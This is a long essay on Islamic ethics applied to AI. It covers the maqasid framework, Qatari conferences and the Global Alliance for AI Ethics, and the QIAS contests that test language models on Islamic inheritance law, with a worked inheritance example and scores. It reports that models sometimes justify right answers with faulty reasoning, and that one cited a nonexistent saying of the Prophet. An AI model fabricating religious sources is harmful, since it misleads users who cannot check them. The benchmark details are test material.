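Raquib and Qadir apply this to software that diagnoses disease. Saving a life is an essential and saving it faster is usually an enhancement, so a hospital should not adopt a faster system that puts more lives at risk than a human doctor would. They also want the people who design and use AI to be virtuous, since people have to apply any set of rules.

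The method leaves a lot to the judgement of the person using it. Raquib and Qadir doubt that anyone yet knows whether self-driving cars will reduce accidents. They add that driving teaches people responsibility and empathy, which they call an "equal social good". But if the cars did save many lives, Raquib and Qadir's own ranking of essentials would seem to favour them, and drivers could learn empathy another way.

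### A test case: ranking job applicants

Raquib and Qadir mention a system that Amazon began developing in 2014 to shortlist job applicants, which turned out to favour men. The table applies the five purposes to software that ranks job applicants. Raquib and Qadir do not go through the case themselves, so the table is an inference from their method.

| Purpose | What it would ask for | Where it leads to conflict |
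|---|---|---|
| Religion | No penalty for a headscarf in a video interview or for time off on pilgrimage | To test for religious bias, someone must collect data on applicants' religion, which many would rather keep private |
| Life | For surgeons or bus drivers, the most reliable way of finding safe candidates | The most reliable way may be a system that nobody can explain |
| Intellect | Reasons that applicants can understand, and recruiters who still use their own judgement | Recruiters who overrule the software may bring back their own prejudices |
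| Lineage | No penalty for career breaks to raise children | Favouring applicants with dependants would disadvantage single people and, where the law expects husbands to support their wives, women |
| Property | A fair chance of a wage for applicants, and lower costs for the employer | The two interests compete directly |

The ranking of levels resolves some of these conflicts. A faster shortlist is an enhancement for the employer, while the wage may be an essential for an applicant, so saving time does not excuse a careless system. Ghaly's account of work also supports this conclusion. He argues that in Islamic ethics responsibility grows with power, and people with less power are owed more protection. The employer and the software company hold most of the power here, so they should have to show that the ranking of applicants is fair.

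The five purposes do not settle who should get the job, because only one applicant can have it and the others may need the wage just as much. Choosing between them requires a principle of fairness, such as merit or need, and the classical list does not include one. The twentieth-century scholar Muhammad al-Ghazali (not his medieval namesake) was among those who added justice and freedom to the list, and other scholars have added honour. These additions make the framework more useful for hiring, but also bring it closer to the secular principles it is supposed to supplement.

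Blocking the means is harder to apply than it looks. Raquib and Qadir would bar courts from using a machine's risk score in sentencing, because a wrong score could ruin a person's life. By the same reasoning, one might forbid ranking software that could wrongly shut people out of work, but human recruiters also make that mistake. To justify a ban, one would have to compare the software's errors with theirs, and Raquib and Qadir distrust this kind of weighing of consequences in utilitarian ethics.

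### Who speaks for the tradition?

Muslims disagree about much of this. Raquib notes that her list of what belongs under each purpose is not agreed upon. Ghaly records that a minority of Sufis, or Muslim mystics, disputed even the value of work because they thought that earning a living showed too little trust in God.

He deals with this by reporting both the majority view and the dissent, and he wants jurists to deliberate collectively with engineers, as they have long done with doctors on bioethics. That should at least produce rulings that fit the technology, although somebody still has to choose the jurists. Raquib and Qadir have more confidence in scripture as a common point of reference. They reported twelve points of agreement from a conference on Islamic ethics and AI that they helped to convene in Lahore in December 2021. Most of the points are general enough to be easy to agree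 on, for example that nobody should use AI to promote injustice.

Governments offer another answer. Hammami told the 2025 conference about the Riyadh Charter on AI in the Islamic world, which ICESCO and Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority drew up as a common reference for ICESCO's member states. The charter emphasizes dignity, justice, equity and solidarity. Though it has official backing, states and scholars may want different things from Islamic ethics. Independent work includes *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026), which develops a framework from fiqh, and *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics* (2023), which recommends a pluralist approach to setting ethical benchmarks for AI.

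Secular philosophers disagree at least as much as Muslim scholars do, yet few people conclude that secular ethics should stay out of AI policy. Disagreement among Muslim scholars becomes a serious problem only when someone needs a single Islamic answer, for instance to score a chatbot.

### A framework both unified and inclusive

The 2025 conference ended with a call for "a unified, culturally inclusive framework" for AI. Hamad Bin Khalifa University (2025) said this meant moving beyond a mainly Western conversation and aligning AI with the moral outlooks of "all global societies". Its press release does not set out the recommendations, so it is unclear how much the organisers wanted to unify.

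The call is incoherent if taken literally, because societies hold contradictory moral views, but a weaker reading makes sense. In 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues compared 84 sets of AI principles and found that more than half included transparency, justice, the avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy. But the documents differed widely on what these principles meant and which mattered most. People from different traditions could therefore agree on procedures, such as testing a system before release and telling users when they are dealing with a machine, while keeping their own reasons for them.

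Some differences would remain manageable. A chatbot that advises on mortgages could ask whether the customer wants to avoid interest, which most Muslim jurists forbid, and adjust its answer, because the choice mainly affects that customer. A social media platform deciding whether to remove a drawing of the Prophet cannot do the same, because its decision will apply both to people who find the drawing deeply offensive and to people who regard its removal as censorship. No framework can reflect both views equally in the result, although it can allow both sides to be heard.

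### Islamic ethics in Muslim countries

In 2024, Siti Liyana Azman argued that Malaysia makes little use of Islamic ethics in its AI policy, which is a problem for anyone who blames the West alone. The argument comes from a student presentation that CILE summarised in two sentences, so it is weak evidence by itself. Azman also mentioned constitutional barriers, which probably include the division of powers, since Malaysia leaves most matters of Islamic law to its states while the federal government makes technology policy.

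Ghaly found something similar in the Gulf. Dubai's 2019 AI principles aimed to be universal and, in his view, hardly showed how Islamic values might shape them. Saudi Arabia's 2022 principles affirmed cultural values but did little to explain what difference those values made. Qatar's 2019 national strategy, which HBKU's Qatar Computing Research Institute helped to produce, called for an ethical framework with local roots, but he found only a passing remark on Islamic philosophy in it.

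Supporters of Ghaly's position could reply that this is Western dominance in practice, since a small country that wants investment has good reason to copy the rules of larger markets. But a simpler explanation is that officials had nothing suitable to adopt. Raquib and Qadir admit that developers lack a ready-made tool for checking whether a project is ethical. Until someone turns maqasid into tests that an engineer can run, a government will find it easier to borrow EU rules.

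### Sponsors and their influence

The website of Sheikha Moza bint Nasser lists the ministries and the defence company Barzan Holdings among the conference's backers. They had an interest in its subject, but military AI still had its own plenary, and HBKU drew attention to that debate afterwards. CILE was also willing to host Hosny's criticism of Arab governments a year earlier and to publish a summary of it.

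The possible gaps concern Qatar and the Arab region. CILE's summary of Hosny's talk names no Arab government. The draft programme for 2025 had sessions on smart cities, security and the future of jobs, but no title mentioned surveillance, censorship or the migrant workers who make up most of Qatar's labour force. Speakers may still have raised these subjects, since programme titles are usually general. The published accounts cannot show whether anyone avoided a topic because of the sponsors. If sponsorship had an effect, it more likely influenced the choice of examples than the range of moral theories.

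Private funding raises the same question. Facebook paid for the Lahore conference through an unrestricted gift, and the organisers said the company had no influence on the agenda. Their twelve points included a call for national and international controls on large technology companies, which is some evidence for that claim.

### The Global Alliance for AI Ethics

HBKU took its case to the United Nations in July 2026, when Qatar's communications minister, Mohammed bin Ali Al Mannai, announced the Global Alliance for AI Ethics (GAAIE) at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Gulf Times' *Qatar announces launch of the Global Alliance for AI Ethics* (2026) reports that he also called for compatible rules between countries, human oversight, and smaller gaps in computing power, data and talent.

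The alliance wants to replace what it sees as a Western monologue with a "polycentric" discussion, with the moral traditions of the Global South helping to set the rules. Ghaly, its co-chair, said that the existing debate had left major civilisations "digitally marginalized". In Geneva, the alliance's new advisory board met experts nominated by the UN to work on a long-term plan for collaboration. Qatar News Agency described two main projects. The Global AI Ethics Observatory is to audit AI systems independently, score them on ethics and compare them. The Global Heritage AI Project is to coordinate efforts to digitise neglected cultural and scholarly archives, as well as material in languages with too little digital text, which the alliance says include Arabic.

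The observatory will have to address the dispute over universal principles. If it gives each system one score, someone has to decide how to weigh values such as privacy and respect for religion against each other. It could instead publish a separate score for each tradition, but then it would need to decide who sets the Islamic one. Ivan Tyukin, a specialist in trustworthy AI, called ethics "nonalgorithmizable" at the 2025 conference, according to Skoltech, and the same doubt applies to a numerical score. Simple factual tests, such as whether a chatbot accurately describes the schools of Islamic law, would be easier to defend.

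The heritage project has a clearer purpose, because a model trained on few Arabic sources learns less of what those sources contain. But a company could train on the new archives and still write the model's instructions without consulting any Muslim scholars. McInerney's criticism also applies, since free archives could become one more resource for large companies to extract. The alliance could reduce that risk by setting conditions on how the archives are used.

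It also proposes moving AI ethics from a "prohibition-focused model" to one that enables innovation. That may please governments and investors, but it fits poorly with the rule that preventing harm comes before gaining benefits, which the Lahore participants endorsed.

Middle East AI News' *Qatar launches Global Alliance for AI Ethics at UN* describes a university as better placed than a ministry to encourage open dialogue, while Qatar News Agency's *GAAIE* (2026) calls the alliance a "Qatari initiative" that strengthens the country's role in digital governance. The Qatar News Agency article also quotes Mohammed Saeed Al Saqtri, a technology expert, who expects the alliance to promote common standards like those of civil aviation. Such standards could cover safety checks and disclosure without addressing deeper values, so they need not contradict the polycentric aim. Auditing a system that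 the Qatari government uses would be a good test of the observatory's independence.

News coverage since August 2026 appears to concern only the launch, with no mention of a published audit, an ethical score or a digitised archive. The alliance is new, though, and any of these would take time to build.

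## What has been published, and how AI performs on Islamic law

CILE's events on AI have produced summaries and notices but, as far as can be established, no volume of research papers. Its researchers have published technical work on AI through a separate project, a series of contests that test language models on Islamic law and learning.

### Publications from the events

CILE put a booklet for the 2021 seminar online, probably a guide to the programme. Its report on the 2024 online school is fuller, with a paragraph or more on each of the nine talks, usually including the main questions from the audience, and two or three sentences on each student presentation. There is also a summary of Kurnaz's 2025 talk on transhumanism.

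On 19 October 2025, three weeks after the large conference in Doha, CILE announced that HBKU's newsletter *Wamdha* had devoted a special edition to the conference. Newsletters usually contain event reports rather than research, and there is no sign of conference proceedings. CILE did not publish the four books discussed at the seminar that followed.

CILE had a firmer plan for publishing papers from the seminar on war. In its call for papers, it promised to publish the accepted papers as a thematic issue of the *Journal of Islamic Ethics* or as a volume in the book series *Studies in Islamic Ethics*, and to pay for open access. Authors had until 31 December 2025 to submit papers of 7,000 to 10,000 words, but CILE later postponed the seminar and may have moved the deadline too. No paper from the seminar appears to have come out yet, which is unsurprising given how long peer review takes. AI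 was only one of the suggested topics, alongside drones and cyber warfare, so a finished volume might contain little about it. The seminar on scripture was due to be held in September 2026, too recently for any papers to have appeared.

### The QIAS contests

QIAS stands for "Question-and-Answer in Islamic Studies Assessment". Ghaly, Rashwani and Al-Khatib organise the contests with Abdessalam Bouchekif, a researcher at HBKU, and other colleagues. CILE advertised the first contest in *QIAS 2025 Shared Task* (2025). The organisers held the contests separately from the Doha events, attaching the 2025 contest to a conference on Arabic language technology in Suzhou, China, and the 2026 contest to a workshop at a language-resources conference in Palma de Mallorca, Spain. Teams downloaded the questions, submitted their systems' answers and described their methods in the proceedings.

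Both contests tested inheritance law. Islamic law sets many heirs' shares as fractions, so a case usually has an exact answer. Reaching it takes several steps, and an early mistake makes the later steps wrong. Suppose a man dies leaving a wife, his father, his mother and two daughters.

1. Decide who inherits. Here all five relatives do. If he had also left a brother, the father would have "blocked" him, and the brother would have received nothing.
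2. Assign the shares. The wife receives 1/8 because there are children (without them she would receive 1/4). The father and mother receive 1/6 each, and the daughters share 2/3.
3. Add them up. In twenty-fourths, the shares are 3, 4, 4 and 16, which makes 27/24, more than the whole estate.
4. Scale every share down in proportion, a step called *'awl*. The easiest way is to replace the denominator 24 with 27.

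| Heir | Prescribed share | In twenty-fourths | Final share | From an estate of $27,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | 1/8 | 3/24 | 3/27 | $3,000 |
| Father | 1/6 | 4/24 | 4/27 | $4,000 |
| Mother | 1/6 | 4/24 | 4/27 | $4,000 |
| Two daughters together | 2/3 | 16/24 | 16/27 | $16,000 |
| Total | | 27/24 | 27/27 | $27,000 |

The wife's share falls from an eighth to a ninth. A chatbot that applied only the Quran's "one eighth" would award her too much, $3,375. Jurists call this case the *minbariyya*, after the pulpit (*minbar*) from which the caliph Ali is said to have solved it.

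If the father had died before his son, and no other male relative could take the remainder, the shares would add up to only 23/24 of the estate. A different adjustment, *radd*, would then divide the spare 1/24 between the mother and daughters in proportion to their shares, while the wife kept her 1/8. In *MAWARITH*, Bouchekif, Gaben and colleagues (2026) found that some models failed to distribute the spare portion, while others reduced the shares even though they added up to less than the whole estate.

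### Multiple choice in 2025

The 2025 contest had two tasks, both multiple-choice. *QIAS 2025* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025) describes 22,000 questions on inheritance: 20,000 for training, 1,000 for development and 1,000 for the final test. Nearly half came from fatwas on the website IslamWeb. The organisers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn these fatwas into questions, which four experts then checked. The other questions came from an online inheritance calculator. Each question had six possible answers, so guessing would score about 17%.

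The other task covered general Islamic knowledge, with questions drawn from 25 classical books. An easy question was how long a resident may wipe over leather socks instead of washing the feet before prayer (a day and a night), and a hard one was how philosophers prove the existence of a necessary being. The paper gives the number of questions as 1,400 in one place and 1,700 in another.

Forty-four teams took part in the development phase, and 17 or 18 reached the final test (the paper gives both figures). Gumball, a team from three Egyptian universities, won the inheritance task with 97.2%. It had trained a version of the open model Qwen3 with only four billion parameters, small enough to run on a good laptop. PuxAI, a Vietnamese team, came first in general knowledge with 93.7%. For comparison, the organisers tested Fanar, an Arabic model whose developers include Elmagarmid and Chawla, who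 spoke at the 2021 seminar. Fanar scored 51.5% on inheritance without special training.

A related study, *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (Bouchekif, Rashwani and colleagues, 2025), compared seven models on the contest's 1,000 development questions, again without special training. OpenAI's o3 scored 93.4%, Gemini 2.5 scored 90.6% and GPT-4.5 scored 74.0%. LLaMA 3, Fanar, Mistral and ALLaM all scored below 50%. ALLaM's score fell from 58.0% on the easier half of the questions to 27.8% on the harder half, whereas o3's fell by only two points. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have replaced all the leading models in the study.

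The study's other finding, that models can give correct answers with faulty explanations, has lasted better. The researchers read the explanations that accompanied 40 correct answers and found basic legal or comprehension errors in 27.5% of ALLaM's, 32.5% of Fanar's and 47% of LLaMA's. In one, LLaMA supported the right answer with a nonexistent saying of the Prophet. Multiple-choice scoring gives such answers full marks despite the errors. Gemini's explanations were consistently sound.

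### Written solutions in 2026

The organisers therefore dropped multiple choice, according to the contest's website (QIAS, 2025). The 2026 contest had no general-knowledge task. Each system received an Arabic description of a family and had to write out a solution, listing the heirs, the blocked relatives, the shares, any adjustment and the final division.

The cases came from MAWARITH, a dataset of 12,500 inheritance problems named after the Arabic word for inheritance law. The researchers generated the cases with an inheritance calculator and rewrote them as ordinary questions. Specialists in Islamic studies added explanations, and Gemini made the style consistent. The dataset covers 36 kinds of heir, some as distant as a cousin's son. The researchers assigned 12,000 cases to training and 500 to the test.

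They also designed a score, MIR-E, which gives partial credit for each stage of the work:

MIR-E = 0.3 × heirs + 0.3 × shares + 0.1 × adjustment + 0.3 × final division

Each part is scored from 0 to 1, and a system receives credit for the adjustment only if all its heirs and shares are correct. Sixteen teams reached the final phase. *QIAS 2026* (Bouchekif, Eltanbouly and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of the eight that also submitted a paper.

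| Team | Method | MIR-E |
|---|---|---|
| CVPD | Open model that looks up similar solved cases | 0.935 |
| Simplicity | Language model lists the heirs; a rule-based program calculates | 0.931 |
| KMS | Instructions to existing models | 0.916 |
| QU-NLP | Small open model with special training | 0.907 |
| PSL | Instructions to existing models | 0.898 |
| AGS-KSU | Instructions to GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.84 |
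| Silah | Fanar with special training | 0.826 |
| UTLM | Instructions to existing models | 0.742 |

According to *CVPD at QIAS 2026* (2026), the winners generated 100,000 solved cases for their system to consult and used a fixed program to check the form of its output. Simplicity came within 0.004 of their score with a very different method, so the result does not favour either.

The organisers concluded that commercial models clearly outperform open ones, which is true when the models are used without added training or reference material. In the MAWARITH paper, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.901 and the five open models scored between 0.328 and 0.437. But CVPD won with an open model of about nine billion parameters, so the right training or reference material can close the gap.

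GPT-5.4 Thinking appears to be the newest model with a published score. It scored 0.84, lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. The gap probably has more to do with the team's instructions or the required output format than with the model's grasp of the law. Developers have since released much stronger models that would probably do better, so the organisers' description of inheritance as "highly challenging" for current models may already be out of date.

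### What a score of 0.9 means

Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average MIR-E score of 0.901, but it got the heirs, shares and adjustment all right in 372 of the 500 test cases, or 74%. The score is higher than the share of fully correct answers because it includes partial credit. The model identified the heirs perfectly in 390 cases. Some of its errors may be harmless, since models sometimes wrote "grandfather" where the instructions required "father's father", which a strict comparison of names can count as a mistake.

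In other respects the score is lenient. A share can be wrong by up to 0.1 and still count as correct. Shares before adjustment are measured as fractions of the estate, so a system could give someone 1/4 instead of 1/6 and still receive credit. The published definition does not specify whether the final division uses fractions or percentages, which makes a large difference in the case of the wife, parents and two daughters. If it uses fractions, a system that did not scale the shares down would still have every heir within 0.1 of the right share and would score 0.9. If it uses percentages, the same margin would be strict and the system would score 0.6.

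Most of the test cases are also fairly simple. Only 39 of the 500 need *'awl* and only five need *radd*, so a system could handle both badly and still do well overall. In the MAWARITH experiments, the researchers gave the models a separate list of the heirs, because many models had trouble with Arabic phrases such as "four daughters of a son's son". Those results therefore measure how well the models apply legal rules and do arithmetic more than how well they understand a family's own account.

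### What the scores mean for muftis

The contests are good evidence that AI can help a mufti with the calculation if someone checks the result. But ordinary inheritance calculators can already do the sums, and the MAWARITH researchers relied on one for their answer key. A language model is useful mainly because it can read a question in everyday words. Simplicity's method seems the most suitable for a mufti, who could check a short list of relatives before the rule-based program divided the estate.

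The QIAS papers report no scores for muftis on the same questions, so they cannot show whether AI is more or less accurate than the people it would assist. They do suggest that muftis can use such a tool more safely than the public can alone, because a mufti would probably recognise an invented verse of the Quran that many questioners would miss.

The 2026 contest also accepted only jurists' majority opinion, whereas a mufti may have to choose between opinions. In the study of seven models, Gemini was asked for the Maliki school's rule on an intersex heir and gave the Shafi'i school's rule instead. When jurists disagreed, the models gave the majority view and left out valid minority ones. The contest's organisers plan to add cases involving pregnancy, missing persons, intersex heirs and several deaths in one family. These would make the test harder, but each case would still come with the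 relevant facts already selected.

In real life, finding those facts is part of a mufti's work. Al-Khatib helped run both contests, yet he would leave the judgement of a person's circumstances to muftis. Ghaly told The Peninsula that human oversight remains essential in interpreting religious texts and giving spiritual guidance. High scores in the contests do not contradict their position, because the contests do not test that kind of judgement.

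Suppose the man with two daughters had irrevocably divorced his wife during his last illness. The schools of law disagree about whether she still inherits. If she does not, the other shares add up to one, so nobody's share shrinks and each parent receives 1/6 instead of 4/27. A program can do either calculation instantly, but the mufti has to find out about the divorce, which the family may not mention, and decide which school's view to apply.
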